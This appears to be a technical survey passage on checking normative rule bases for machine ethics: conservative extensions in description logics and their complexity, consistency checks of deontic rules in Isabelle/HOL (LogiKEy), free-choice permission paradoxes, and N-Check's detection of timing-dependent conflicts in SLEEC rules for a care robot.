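Each test uses the same replacement throughout the amendment, which prevents new words from introducing new conclusions in the old vocabulary. For example, in the pair *refuse* → O *respect* and O(*respect* → ¬*call*), the rule about refusals passes only with "true" and the rule about calling only with "false". The pair therefore fails both tests, as it should, because it is not conservative. If two amendments both pass with "false", so does their union, so they don't need to be tested together.

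An amendment that passes the locality test is conservative, but many conservative amendments fail it. The definition of *emergency* fails when the term is replaced with "false", because the result means that no patient has fallen without refusing help. It also fails with "true", because the result means that every patient has. A sensible procedure would therefore set aside explicit definitions first and apply the test to the rest. An amendment that still fails may be conservative, but the staff need a stronger method to find out.

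### Decision procedures for ontologies

A decision procedure stops with the right answer for every amendment. The best-studied procedures for conservativity are for description logics, in which a concept such as *Nurse* stands for a set of individuals and a role such as *approver* stands for a relation between individuals. In ALC, the basic description logic from the example of the two approvers, ∃*approver*.*Nurse* is the set of things with some approver who is a nurse, and ∀*approver*.*Nurse* is the set of things whose approvers are all nurses. An ontology is a finite set of inclusions such as *Procedure* ⊑ ∃*approver*.*Nurse*, which means every procedure has an approver who is a nurse. A witness is a concept that could have members before the amendment and cannot have any after it.

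Ghilardi and colleagues study four problems for ontologies in ALC:

- decide whether an enlarged ontology is a conservative extension of the old one;
- decide whether the union of two ontologies is a conservative extension of both;
- if an extension is not conservative, compute a witness that is as short as possible;
- do the same for a chosen protected vocabulary.

The web-service example from Ghilardi and colleagues starts with an ontology that states only that every web service has a provider, an input and an output. The developer's first amendment adds a special kind of service that takes an integer and an array, and states that no integer is an array. The "false" version of the locality test shows that this amendment is conservative, because every new sentence is true if there are no services of the new kind, no integers and no arrays. Ghilardi and colleagues say the extension would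 not be conservative if witnesses could include number restrictions, and they propose a web service with at most one input as the witness. This seems to be a mistake, since such a service is still possible as long as it is not of the new kind. A real witness appears only after the developer's next step, which makes a user ID compulsory.

The algorithm treats each candidate witness as a tree, with individuals as nodes and roles as branches. For each tree, it records the root's type, which is a complete list of the concepts in the old ontology that apply to the root. It also records the set of all ways in which the amendment's concepts could apply to the root without contradiction. If this set is empty, the old ontology allows the tree but the enlarged one does not, so the tree describes a witness. The algorithm starts with single-node trees and combines them into larger ones until it finds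 an empty set or larger trees produce no new records. It always stops because there are only finitely many possible records.

The test can take a long time because there can be so many records. An amendment of length *m* allows up to about 2^*m* combinations of its concepts, and therefore up to 2^(2^*m*) sets of combinations. Ghilardi and colleagues prove that the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete: an algorithm can solve it in doubly exponential time, which grows like 2^(2^*m*), and it is as hard as any problem solvable in that time. When the whole old vocabulary is protected, the time is doubly exponential in the length of the amendment but only singly exponential in the length of the old ontology. Reasoning in ALC already takes exponential time in the worst case, so they argue that testing a small amendment to a large ontology is not much harder than the reasoning that existing tools perform.

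This advantage disappears when people protect only part of the old vocabulary, as the care robot's staff need to do. The running time of the check then becomes doubly exponential in the size of the old ontology as well. For example, a hospital's rule base might already contain a long pandemic protocol in which every rule applies only if *pandemic* holds. A one-line amendment stating that *pandemic* always holds would activate the whole protocol, so testing the amendment's effect on the protected words is as hard as testing the protocol itself. Ghilardi and colleagues use an amendment of this kind in their proof.

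Witnesses can also be extremely long. In one family of examples, the old ontology stays the same, the amendment's length grows with the square of a number *n*, and every witness is at least 2^(2^*n* − 1) symbols long, which is more than two billion for *n* = 5. The amendment uses new words to count the levels of a tree, but a witness may contain only old words, so it has to include every branch of the tree. In the worst case, the shortest witness is triply exponential in length. Nobody could review a witness that long, but these examples are artificial, and the care robot's witness contains only two words.

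### Where algorithms run out

The difficulty of deciding whether an amendment is conservative depends on what the rule language can express. In the small logic EL, ordinary reasoning takes polynomial time, but Lutz and Wolter prove that deciding conservativity is EXPTIME-complete, so it takes singly exponential time in the worst case. Lutz, Walther and Wolter find in *Conservative Extensions in Expressive Description Logics* that the problem stays in 2EXPTIME (doubly exponential time) when the language has inverse roles (such as "is an approver of" alongside "has as approver") and counting. Adding names for particular individuals to those features makes the problem undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

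*Conservative Extensions in Guarded and Two-Variable Fragments* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2017) looks for similar limits in first-order logic. The two-variable fragment, FO², allows only two variables, *x* and *y*, in a sentence. The guarded fragment, GF, allows statements about "all" or "some" individuals only if equality or a relation in the vocabulary connects the individuals involved. Conservativity is undecidable in both fragments and in any fragment that contains either one, but decidable in their overlap, GF².

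| Language | What it allows | Deciding conservativity |
|---|---|---|
| EL | "and" and "some" | EXPTIME-complete |
| ALC | also "or", "not" and "only" | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| ALCQI | also counting and inverse roles | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| ALCQIO | also names for individuals | undecidable |
| GF² | two variables, guarded statements | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| FO² | two variables | undecidable |
| GF³ | three variables, guarded statements | undecidable |

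Jung and colleagues prove that conservativity is undecidable for GF³ by describing a simple computer with two counters. The old sentence requires the computer to have a next state whenever it has not halted. The added sentence is true if the computer runs forever or if the description of its run contains an error. A witness exists exactly when the computer halts, and it is a description of the complete, error-free run. A program that decides conservativity could therefore decide whether any such computer halts, which is known to be impossible.

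A rule base can easily cross this line. A hospital might want a rule that names the chief physician, another that limits how many patients a nurse may look after, and a third about everyone a given nurse looks after. A language with all three features is at least as expressive as ALCQIO. A program can still detect that an amendment is not conservative, because whether a sentence is consistent with a rule base remains decidable in ALCQIO, GF and FO². It can test possible witnesses one by one and will eventually find one if it exists. But if the amendment is conservative, the search may never end.

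The model-theoretic test is harder still. Lutz and colleagues show that it is undecidable even in ALC. They also point out that an amendment that passes the test cannot change the answers to questions about particular people. An amendment that merely proves no new general rule in the old vocabulary may still change those answers, because description logics usually keep facts about individuals separate from general rules, and so the earlier argument about new facts does not carry over. The staff can still prove by hand that a particular amendment passes the model-theoretic test, by showing how to extend every old model.

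### Rule bases with obligation operators

Most of these results are about ontologies, but ALC is closely related to the logic of obligation. If *acceptable* is a role that connects each world to its acceptable worlds, then O *p* corresponds to ∀*acceptable*.*p* and P *p* to ∃*acceptable*.*p*. The no-conflicts axiom of standard deontic logic becomes the inclusion ⊤ ⊑ ∃*acceptable*.⊤, where ⊤ is the concept that applies to everything. This inclusion requires every world to have at least one acceptable world. If the rules must hold in every world, the rule base is an ALC ontology and the algorithm of Ghilardi and colleagues applies to it directly.

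The care robot's rules are premises about the actual world only, which makes the problem somewhat easier. For this case in modal logic K, which is standard deontic logic without the no-conflicts axiom, Ghilardi and colleagues report that the problem is co-NEXPTIME-complete when the whole old vocabulary is protected. This means, roughly, that every non-conservative amendment has evidence of its non-conservativity that a program can check in exponential time, although finding the evidence may take longer. If no rule puts one O inside another, adding the premise P(*fall* ∨ ¬*fall*) to the old base has the same effect as the no-conflicts axiom, so the co-NEXPTIME upper bound also holds for standard deontic logic.

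When there are only a few protected words, a program can try every case. If the rules contain no O inside another O, the witnesses need not contain one either. A complete description of falls and refusals then specifies which of the four combinations of *fall* and *refuse* holds in the actual world and which occur in acceptable worlds. At least one combination must occur in an acceptable world, so the second part has 15 possibilities, giving 4 × 15 = 60 descriptions. The old base is consistent with all 60. The three-rule base is consistent with 45, and the other 15 are exactly those in which the patient has fallen and refuses help.

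The number of descriptions grows very quickly with the number of protected words. Protecting all four of the care robot's words gives 16 × 65,535 descriptions, or just over a million, and protecting ten words gives a number with more than 300 digits. Keeping the protected vocabulary small therefore reduces work as well as unwanted warnings.

An alternative is to compute the retraction of the enlarged base, which is everything it proves in the protected words, and check whether the old base already proves it. In modal logic K, a single finite sentence can always express the retraction of a finite set of premises, but for ALC ontologies even a finite set of sentences may not be enough. For example, if an ontology uses unprotected words to describe an endless chain of alternating day and night shifts, the retraction may have to describe chains of every length, which no finite set of sentences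 in the protected words can do.

None of the works discussed here presents a tool for checking whether an amendment to a rule base with obligation operators is conservative. Ghilardi and colleagues leave practical implementations to future research, even for ALC. A team with such a rule base could still run the case-by-case check by giving each description to an ordinary theorem prover for standard deontic logic, once with the old rules and once with the amendment added.

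## What does a theorem prover's consistency check establish?

A rule base needs only one model to be consistent, so consistency is easier to check than conservativity. Existing software can check it for rules with obligation operators. *Designing Normative Theories of Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a method for building ethical and legal rule bases and testing them with general-purpose theorem provers and model finders.

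### A logic of obligation inside higher-order logic

LogiKEy's bottom layer is higher-order logic (HOL), usually in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. On top of it, a designer adds a deontic logic, then the ethical or legal rules, and finally an application, such as a component that vets a robot's proposed actions. The designer defines the deontic logic's operators in HOL to avoid writing a new prover for every deontic logic. A deontic sentence becomes a property that each possible world either has or lacks. For standard deontic logic, the designer introduces a relation from each world to its acceptable worlds and defines O *p* as true at a world when *p* is true in all of that world's acceptable worlds. The designer also postulates that every world has at least one acceptable world, which yields the no-conflicts axiom.

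Isabelle's existing tools can now handle deontic sentences. Sledgehammer sends a conjecture to several automatic provers and uses their results to build a proof that Isabelle checks. Nitpick, a model finder, fixes a small number of worlds and individuals, searches for an interpretation that makes every sentence true, and tries other sizes if it finds none.

Definitions of the right form are conservative, so defining O cannot create new conclusions that can be stated without O. The definition can still fail to capture the logic the designer had in mind, so LogiKEy also calls for a proof of faithfulness, which shows that a sentence is valid in the original logic exactly when its translation is valid in HOL. *Reasoning with Epistemic Rights and Duties* (Lawniczak, Pasetto and colleagues, 2025) gives such a proof for a logic in which a question can create a duty to answer. For example, a company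 must answer someone who asks whether it is processing their personal data, but need not answer someone who asks how its proprietary software works.

Rules about the world have no such protection, because the designer enters them as axioms. *Many Logics, One Methodology* (Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto, 2026) recommends building the logic from definitions, then adding the rules as separate axioms that anyone can inspect. If a contradiction then appears, the designer knows to look for its source among the axioms.

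The larger case study that Benzmüller and colleagues describe contains both definitions and axioms. It concerns the philosopher Alan Gewirth's Principle of Generic Consistency, which states that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept that all such agents have a right to freedom and well-being. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller formalised Gewirth's argument in Isabelle and fixed some minor flaws that the provers helped to reveal. The formalisation defines a person as having a right to something if it ought to be that nobody interferes with it. It takes as an axiom that freedom and well-being are necessary for every purpose. Isabelle confirms that Gewirth's conclusion follows from the axioms, but any conclusion would follow if the axioms contradicted each other, so a verified proof gives a moral principle little support unless its premises are consistent.

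### Three possible results

After an amendment, the designer asks Nitpick for a model and asks the provers for a contradiction. There are three possible results:

- **Nitpick finds a model.** The rule base is consistent, and it does not prove any sentence that is false in the model.
- **A prover derives a contradiction.** The rule base is inconsistent, so even its correct answers are worthless. The proof lists the axioms it uses, and at least one of them has to change.
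- **Neither happens.** The rule base may be consistent or inconsistent.

The third result is always possible in HOL because HOL is undecidable. Some procedures always reach an answer for propositional rules in standard deontic logic, but people often need rules about all patients or all data.

Contradictions can go unnoticed for a long time. Benzmüller and colleagues recount that the prover LEO-II found a previously unknown inconsistency in Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God. Whether a set of rules is consistent can also depend on the logic. An obligation to call and an obligation not to call (O *call* and O ¬*call*) are inconsistent in standard deontic logic but consistent in logics that tolerate conflicts, so a model in one of those logics does not show that a robot can fulfil all its duties.

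### A duty to erase data and a duty to keep it

Benzmüller and colleagues test a small rule base about the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It concerns personal data that belongs to Peter, a European. For this data, their axioms in standard deontic logic amount to the following:

- *protected*: the GDPR protects the data.
- *protected* → O *lawful*: if the GDPR protects the data, the company must process it lawfully.
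- (*protected* ∧ ¬*lawful*) → O *erase*: if the company has processed protected data unlawfully, it must erase the data.
- O((*protected* ∧ *lawful*) → ¬*erase*): it ought to be that the company keeps protected data that it has processed lawfully.
- ¬*lawful*: the company has processed the data unlawfully.

All of these except ¬*lawful* hold in every world. The duty to keep data comes from a source other than the GDPR, such as the company's agreement with its customer.

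Nitpick finds no model. This alone would not prove the rules inconsistent, but a prover derives a contradiction within a few milliseconds. The reasoning is as follows:

1. The data is protected and the company has processed it unlawfully, so O *erase*.
2. The data is protected, so O *lawful*. It is protected in the acceptable worlds too, so O(*protected* ∧ *lawful*).
3. From line 2 and the duty to keep lawfully processed data, it follows that O ¬*erase*.
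4. Lines 1 and 3 contradict the no-conflicts axiom.

The prover's proof uses every axiom in the base, so it does not identify the faulty one. Isabelle also proves that it is obligatory to kill Mary, who appears in the example but has nothing to do with Peter's data. This is deontic explosion, so deleting the no-conflicts axiom would remove the contradiction but leave the duty to kill Mary.

The axioms were faulty before anyone added the violation, ¬*lawful*. Lines 2 and 3 do not use ¬*lawful*, so the other axioms already prove O ¬*erase*. With ¬*lawful*, they would also prove O *erase*, and the two obligations cannot both hold. The other axioms therefore prove *lawful*, which means that the company has processed Peter's data lawfully, although nobody has checked.

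This conclusion depends on the duty to keep data. Without it, the rules have a model in which the company has processed the data unlawfully, and in the only acceptable world it processes the data lawfully and erases it. Adding the duty to keep data is therefore not a conservative extension over {*protected*, *lawful*}. The witness is *protected* ∧ ¬*lawful*, the case the duty to erase was written for.

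A consistency check at that point would have passed, because a single world in which the company processes the data lawfully and keeps it satisfies all the rules. A check over the factual vocabulary would have detected the problem as soon as someone added the duty to keep data. The designer could have run this check by using a prover to test whether *lawful* follows from the rules, or by using Nitpick to search for a model in which *lawful* is false.

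### The same rules in another logic

Lennart Åqvist's system E has a two-place operator, O(*q*/*p*), which means that *q* is obligatory given *p*. Its models rank worlds by how good they are. A world is one of the best *p*-worlds if *p* is true in it and it is at least as good as every other world where *p* is true. O(*q*/*p*) is true if *q* is true in all the best *p*-worlds. Benzmüller and colleagues restate the three duties in this logic:

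- O(*lawful*/*protected*)
- O(*erase*/*protected* ∧ ¬*lawful*)
- O(¬*erase*/*protected* ∧ *lawful*)

Nitpick now finds a model even with the violation included, and the provers run out of time without finding a contradiction. Nitpick also finds a model in which killing Mary is not obligatory. Two worlds are enough to show how the duties are compatible. In the better world, the company processes the data lawfully and keeps it. In the actual world, which is worse, it has processed the data unlawfully and erases it.

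This solution requires software that uses system E to put the relevant facts into the condition of every question. If someone asks what is obligatory without stating any condition, the rules imply that the company should keep the data, because the best worlds overall are lawful ones. To learn that it must erase the data, the company has to ask what is obligatory given that it processed the data unlawfully.

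Even that is not enough for the care robot. Its three rules become O(*call*/*fall*), O(*record*/*refuse*) and O(¬*call*/*refuse*). They no longer imply that a patient cannot both fall and refuse help, because the best worlds with a fall can be ones without a refusal, and vice versa. For the same reason, they also do not determine what the robot should do given *fall* ∧ *refuse*. It has no duty either to call a nurse or not to call one, or even to record the refusal. The rule base passes a consistency check, which does not reveal this gap.

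System E also makes consistency very easy to achieve, because its models need not contain a best world. For example, a model can have three worlds in which the same facts hold, each better than the next in a circle. None of them is at least as good as both the others, so there is no best world under any condition, and every sentence of the form O(*q*/*p*) is vacuously true. Any set of such duties is therefore consistent in system E, as long as the facts are consistent. Even O(*call*/*refuse*) and O(¬*call*/*refuse*) together would pass the check when a patient is refusing help.

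So finding a model of the data-protection duties in system E is almost no evidence of whether they conflict. The model in which nobody has to kill Mary is better evidence, because it must contain a best world where nobody kills her. A stricter test would require a model in which it is not obligatory to kill Mary given that the company has processed Peter's data unlawfully. The two worlds described above pass this test if Mary survives in both.

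The choice of logic can change the result of a consistency check, so it helps to be able to switch logics easily. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) applies LogiKEy to the reasoning of language models and treats the logic as a parameter, which lets the same tools test an argument under different logics.

### When the amendment changes the logic

An amendment can also change the rules of reasoning themselves. Suppose the care robot may call a nurse or the patient's family. Most people would take this to mean that the robot can choose, so that both calls are permitted. In standard deontic logic, P(*x* ∨ *y*) implies only that at least one of *x* and *y* is permitted. Logicians have therefore considered adding a principle of free-choice permission:

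- P(*x* ∨ *y*) → P *x* ∧ P *y*

Adding this to standard deontic logic produces a contradiction, even though it looks harmless. Let *t* stand for *call* ∨ ¬*call*, which is a theorem of the logic.

1. Since *t* is a theorem, O *t*.
2. *t* ∨ ¬*t* is also a theorem, so O(*t* ∨ ¬*t*). By the no-conflicts axiom, P(*t* ∨ ¬*t*).
3. By free choice, P ¬*t*.
4. P ¬*t* is short for ¬O ¬¬*t*, which is equivalent to ¬O *t*. This contradicts line 1.

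The proof uses no facts and no rules about patients, so every rule base in this logic becomes inconsistent, even an empty one. A consistency check detects this immediately.

One response is to weaken the logic. Line 1 needs the principle that theorems are obligatory, which is odd anyway, since nobody can fail to bring about a tautology. Suppose we drop it but keep the no-conflicts axiom, along with the rule that if *p* → *q* is a theorem, then so is O *p* → O *q*. The contradiction goes away, but so do all duties:

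1. Suppose O *p*, for any *p* at all.
2. *p* → *t* and *p* → (*t* ∨ ¬*t*) are theorems, so O *t* and O(*t* ∨ ¬*t*).
3. By the no-conflicts axiom, P(*t* ∨ ¬*t*).
4. By free choice, P ¬*t*, which again means ¬O *t*. This contradicts line 2, so ¬O *p*.

The weaker logic is consistent, because its axioms are all true if nothing is obligatory and everything is permitted. A model finder would therefore find a model. But the old rule *fall* → O *call* now yields ¬*fall*, and *refuse* → O *record* yields ¬*refuse*, so the robot would conclude that patients never fall and never refuse help. A check over {*fall*, *refuse*} would find both as witnesses, even though neither appears in the amendment.

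Another response is to make P a separate operator, often called strong permission, instead of defining it as ¬O¬. This doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a permission for one act can spread to every other act. Suppose the robot may wait. If permission carries over to whatever an act implies, the robot may wait or lock the door, and by free choice it may lock the door. *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) calls this the permission explosion problem and avoids it by letting a permission for *x* or *y* yield a strong permission for *x* only if *x* is not forbidden. This condition would be useless in standard deontic logic, where "not forbidden" and "permitted" mean the same thing.

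Blocking the step from "may wait" to "may wait or lock the door" does not solve the problem either. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) gives an example in which, even without that step, unrestricted free choice permits someone not to pay a bill they are obliged to pay.

### Models in which no rule applies

A model finder searches for any model, and the easiest one to find is often one where none of the rules applies. For the care robot, that is a case where the patient has neither fallen nor refused help. Finding such a model doesn't show whether the robot can obey all its rules together.

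A model of standard deontic logic with only one world cannot show that rules about violations are consistent with an actual violation. That world must be its own acceptable world, so O *p* is true exactly when *p* is, and everyone does everything they ought to do.

The remedy is to specify which case the model should contain. For the care robot, the staff can search for a model in which *fall* and *refuse* are both true, and Nitpick will find none. With more rules, they could test every pair of conditions, but some conflicts involve three rules. For example, one rule might require the robot to call a nurse or the family, while a second forbids calling a nurse and a third forbids calling the family. The robot can obey any two of these rules together, but not all three. Conflicts that depend on the order and timing of events need a different kind of search.

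### Rules that have only infinite models

Nitpick searches only for finite models, so it cannot confirm the consistency of a rule base whose models are all infinite. Even ordinary-looking rules can have this property. Suppose a hospital's rule base states that every shift has a later shift, that no shift is later than itself, and that if one shift is later than a second and the second is later than a third, then the first is later than the third. These rules are consistent, since the shifts could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on forever. But they have no finite model, because a finite set of shifts would include a last one, with no later shift.

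This problem has arisen with STIT logics, which are logics of agency that describe what an agent "sees to it that" happens. Benzmüller and colleagues report that Meder embedded a temporal version, T-STIT, in HOL but got no useful response from the model finders, because the logic requires infinite models. Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, reports a similar experience with Temporal Deontic STIT Logic. The provers established most of its axioms and refuted none, but Nitpick found no model, presumably because there are only infinite ones. Nitpick's failure doesn't confirm this explanation, since it would also have found no model if the embedding had been inconsistent.

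The same study tried two simpler replacements, both of which added agents to an existing logic of conditional duties. Nitpick found models with up to two worlds for one of them. The other was more flexible about who has which duties, but this made it harder to test, and Nitpick found no model with more than one world. It also could not easily express duties that arise from violations.

An amendment can also rule out every finite model of a rule base, and Nitpick can then no longer show that the rule base is consistent. Benzmüller and colleagues (2026) start with a version of Gödel's axioms for which Nitpick finds a model with a single entity. They then assume that infinitely many entities exist, as someone who believes that numbers exist would, and this rules out every finite model. Theorem provers can still find a contradiction after such a change, if there is one. To show that there is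 none, someone has to describe an infinite model by hand, as the numbering of the shifts does.

### Re-running stored tests

The designers of a rule base can rerun a set of tests after each amendment, as programmers do after changing their code. The designers keep one list of sentences that should follow from the rules and another of sentences that should not. Provers try to prove each sentence on the first list, and Nitpick looks for a countermodel to each sentence on the second.

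LogiKEy studies contain tests of this kind. In Lawniczak's encoding of duties from the AI Act, a high-risk system fails to comply with the requirements. The provers derive a duty to inform the authorities, and Nitpick finds a countermodel to a duty to kill everyone. The study also tested its two replacement logics this way. For each, the provers re-proved all but one of a set of known lemmas about the original logic.

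The two lists detect different problems. Adding rules never removes a conclusion, so re-proving the first list after an addition is pointless, and even an inconsistent base would pass. The first list is useful when someone edits a rule or changes the logic. For example, the data-protection rules prove O *erase* in standard deontic logic, but they prove that duty only under a condition in system E. If O *erase* had been on the list, re-proving the list would have revealed the change.

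The second list detects unwanted new conclusions and can be used to record past mistakes. Benzmüller and colleagues describe a known paradox that had been reintroduced, unnoticed, into a large metaphysical theory, Edward Zalta's Principia Logico-Metaphysica. It was discovered when Kirchner embedded the theory in Isabelle/HOL. If the paradoxical conclusion had been on a list of sentences that the theory must not prove, a routine test might have caught it earlier.

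How much the second list catches depends on what people think to put on it. If the care robot's staff had listed only ¬*fall* and ¬*refuse*, their original amendment would have passed, because the three rules prove neither. They would have needed to list ¬(*fall* ∧ *refuse*). A finite list normally covers only some of the sentences that must stay unprovable, but it can cover all of them when the protected vocabulary is small. Here, the staff could list the negations of all 60 descriptions of falls and refusals. If an amendment puts no O inside another O, and Nitpick finds a countermodel to each negation after the amendment is added, the staff have shown that the amendment is conservative over {*fall*, *refuse*}.

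## How are conflicts found that arise only in some situations?

The care robot's rules so far do not mention time. In practice, a refusal might bind the robot for half an hour and a fall might require it to call a nurse within five minutes, so whether the rules conflict depends on when the patient refuses and when the patient falls. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) presents N-Check, a method for finding such conflicts in SLEEC rules, and its software, LEGOS-SLEEC.

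### Rules with deadlines

SLEEC rules are sentences in a small formal language that reads like English. Some names in a rule stand for events, which happen at an instant and begin with a capital letter, such as *Fall*. Others stand for measures, which the robot can read at any time, such as *underDressed*. Five words hold a rule together:

- *when* introduces the event that triggers the rule, sometimes with a condition on measures.
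- *then* introduces the response, an event that must happen or, after *not*, must not happen.
- *within* sets a time limit for the response.
- *unless* introduces an exception, which may come with a different response.
- *otherwise* introduces a fallback in case the robot misses the deadline.

In this language, the care robot's rule about falls and the staff's amendment might look like this:

- when Fall then CallNurse within 5 minutes
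- when Refusal then not CallNurse within 30 minutes

A trace is a finite list of moments, each with a time, the events that happen then, and the values of the measures. A trace fulfils a duty to act if the required event happens between the trigger and the deadline, inclusive, and it fulfils a ban if the forbidden event does not happen in that period. A rule set accepts a trace if the trace obeys every rule in the set.

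N-Check removes "unless" before analysis by splitting a rule into cases. "When Fall then CallNurse within 5 minutes unless refusing" becomes "when Fall and not refusing then CallNurse within 5 minutes". A rule with several exceptions is harder to read correctly. Suppose the robot must call a nurse after a fall, unless the patient refuses, in which case it records the refusal, unless the patient is bleeding, in which case it calls an ambulance. If the patient is bleeding and has not refused, the robot calls an ambulance under N-Check's reading, because the last exception that applies overrides everything before it. Troquard and colleagues treat the exception for bleeding as part of the exception for refusals, so in their translation the robot calls a nurse. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) objects to translations that treat "unless" as an inclusive "or", because two exceptions in a row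 can then combine in two ways that are not equivalent. Rule writers need to know which reading their tool uses, because otherwise it may correctly analyse a rule they did not intend.

### A refusal at minute 0 and a fall at minute 10

Suppose the patient refuses help at minute 0 and falls at minute 10.

1. Because of the refusal, the robot must not call a nurse from minute 0 to minute 30.
2. Because of the fall, it must call a nurse between minute 10 and minute 15.
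3. The ban covers all of that time, so the robot will break a rule whatever it does.

At minute 10 the robot has broken no rule, but every possible continuation breaks at least one. Feng and colleagues call this a situational conflict. A rule has a situational conflict if events can unfold without breaking any rule until that rule applies, but every continuation from that point breaks at least one rule in the set. The refusal followed by the fall is a witness like those described earlier, but it describes a course of events rather than a single case.

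Small differences in timing can determine whether the rules conflict. A fall at minute 25 still leads to a conflict, because the deadline and the end of the ban are both at minute 30. After a fall at minute 26, the robot can wait and call at minute 31. If the patient falls at minute 0 and refuses help at minute 3, a robot that called a nurse at minute 2 has already done its duty. A robot that has not called yet must call by minute 5 but may not call until after minute 33.

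To find such cases by program, LEGOS-SLEEC translates the rules into a first-order logic whose variables range over records, such as "a fall at minute 10". For the care robot, the translation amounts to two sentences:

- For every fall *f*, there is a call *c* with time(*f*) ≤ time(*c*) ≤ time(*f*) + 5.
- For every refusal *r*, there is no call *c* with time(*r*) ≤ time(*c*) ≤ time(*r*) + 30.

Adding a refusal at minute 0 and a fall at minute 10 makes the sentences unsatisfiable, meaning that no collection of records makes them all true. The sentence about falls requires a call between minutes 10 and 15, but the sentence about refusals excludes any call between minutes 0 and 30. A solver called LEGOS searches for a collection of records that makes all the sentences true. If it finds one, the records form a trace that people can read. If it proves that none exists, LEGOS-SLEEC uses the proof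 to highlight the parts of the rules that cause the problem.

### Five checks

N-Check looks for five kinds of problem, and each becomes a question about satisfiability:

| Problem | What the solver looks for | There is a problem if |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | a trace that obeys all the rules and triggers this one | no such trace exists |
| Redundancy | a trace that obeys all the other rules and breaks this one | no such trace exists |
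| Restrictiveness | a trace that obeys all the rules and contains a desirable behaviour | no such trace exists |
| Insufficiency | a trace that obeys all the rules and contains an undesirable behaviour | such a trace exists |
| Situational conflict | a past that breaks no rule and ends with this rule's response blocked | such a past exists |

A rule is in **vacuous conflict** if every situation that triggers it forces the robot to break some rule. This is the extreme case of a situational conflict. The rule about falls would be in vacuous conflict if the staff added "when Fall then not CallNurse within 10 minutes". An ordinary consistency check would pass that amendment because the robot can follow every rule if nobody falls, but N-Check requires the trigger to occur. The staff's actual amendment passes N-Check's test for vacuous conflict because a patient can fall without having refused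 help.

A redundant rule excludes no trace that the other rules accept, so adding one changes nothing. "When Fall then CallNurse within 10 minutes" would be redundant, because the robot already has to call within five. A redundant amendment may be a sign that whoever wrote it misread the old rules. Sometimes a rule is redundant only because of several other rules combined. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a robot must give a signal as soon as someone asks it to open the curtains, and must open them within 20 minutes of the signal. A rule that it must open them within 30 minutes of the request then adds nothing, but the same rule would add a constraint if the robot had 40 minutes after the signal.

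An amendment can also make an old rule redundant. If the staff add a duty to call within two minutes of a fall, the five-minute rule no longer adds any requirement. But if they delete the five-minute rule and later withdraw the amendment, the robot will have no duty to call.

A rule set is too restrictive if it prevents the system from doing something it must be able to do. To check for this, people have to describe the desirable behaviour themselves. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, two rules look reasonable and do not conflict with each other. A robot must call for support within 10 minutes of a fall, and must leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. It therefore always leaves within 25 minutes of the fall, although the designers wanted it to be able to stay with the user for at least 30.

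The care robot's staff could describe a case in which a patient refuses help and falls ten minutes later, and the robot calls a nurse within five minutes. The amendment excludes this case, so the check would detect the problem. If they described only the fall and the call, the check would miss it, because one acceptable trace is enough to pass and the solver could choose one in which the patient never refused help.

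A rule set is **insufficient** if the robot can obey every rule and still do something that people wanted to prevent. Someone again has to describe the behaviour, and it may be unclear whether that behaviour is bad. In one study, people debated whether a health-monitoring system should let patients disconnect their own sensors.

Adding a rule can only reduce the set of accepted traces, so it can remove insufficiency or introduce restrictiveness, but it cannot introduce insufficiency or remove restrictiveness. Adding an "unless" clause with no alternative response has the opposite effect because it allows more traces. The staff should therefore run the restrictiveness check after adding a rule and the insufficiency check after adding such an exception. They should run both checks after adding an exception that includes its own response.

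### Blocked responses

Four of the five checks look for a single trace. Situational conflicts are harder to detect because a program has to find a past and then rule out every future that could follow it. N-Check avoids this by looking for a simpler sign of conflict in the present.

An obligation is active from the moment it arises until the robot fulfils or breaks it. An active duty to act is blocked if a ban on the same action lasts at least until the duty's deadline. An active ban is blocked if the robot has a duty to perform the banned action by a deadline no later than the end of the ban. In both cases, the opposing obligation must be forced, meaning the robot has no permitted alternative to fulfilling it. When the patient falls at minute 10, the duty to call expires at minute 15 and the ban at minute 30. The ban is forced because the rule about refusals has no fallback, so the duty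 to call is blocked.

Feng and colleagues prove that a rule has a situational conflict if its response is blocked at the moment the rule applies. The solver therefore only has to find a past that breaks no rule and ends with a blocked response.

Fallbacks show why it matters whether an obligation is forced. Suppose the staff change the rule about falls:

- when Fall then CallNurse within 5 minutes otherwise CallFamily within 5 minutes

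If the refusal comes at minute 0 and the fall at minute 10, the robot still can't fulfill its duty to call a nurse, but the rules don't conflict because it can let the deadline pass at minute 15 and call the family by minute 20. The duty to call the family begins only when the first deadline has passed, so the patient lies on the floor for at least five minutes before then, which the staff might also want to change. Now suppose another rule forbids calling the family for an hour after the patient asks for privacy, and the patient asked at minute 5. The robot can then call neither the nurse nor the family, so the three rules conflict, although it could obey any two of them together.

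Whether an obligation is forced can depend on whether its alternatives are blocked, which in turn depends on whether other obligations are forced. Writing out all these dependencies in advance could make the formula exponentially long, so the solver expands the definitions only as needed.

### Conflicts that the method misses

A blocked response proves that there is a conflict, but there can be a conflict without one. Go back to the original rule about falls, leave out the rule about refusals, and add two others:

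- when CallNurse then Announce within 1 minute
- when QuietRequest then not Announce within 30 minutes

The robot must tell the patient aloud that it has called a nurse, and must not make announcements for half an hour after someone asks for quiet. If someone asks for quiet at minute 0 and the patient falls at minute 10, the robot has to call by minute 15 and therefore make an announcement by minute 16, but the ban lasts until minute 30. The conflict is already unavoidable when the patient falls. However, no rule forbids the call, so the duty to call is not blocked and the method does not report the rule about falls in this situation.

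Feng and colleagues call such conflicts transitive, because they come from obligations that arise only later. To detect this one at minute 10, a program would have to show that a violation follows no matter when the robot calls. They leave such detection to future work.

In this example the solver can still find a conflict, because if the robot calls at minute 12, the duty to announce the call is blocked at once. But the diagnosis would point to the rules about announcements and quiet, and could leave out the fall, so the staff might conclude that the robot should not have called. The definition of a situational conflict counts the robot's own actions as part of the past, so it doesn't distinguish situations the robot got itself into from those it could not avoid.

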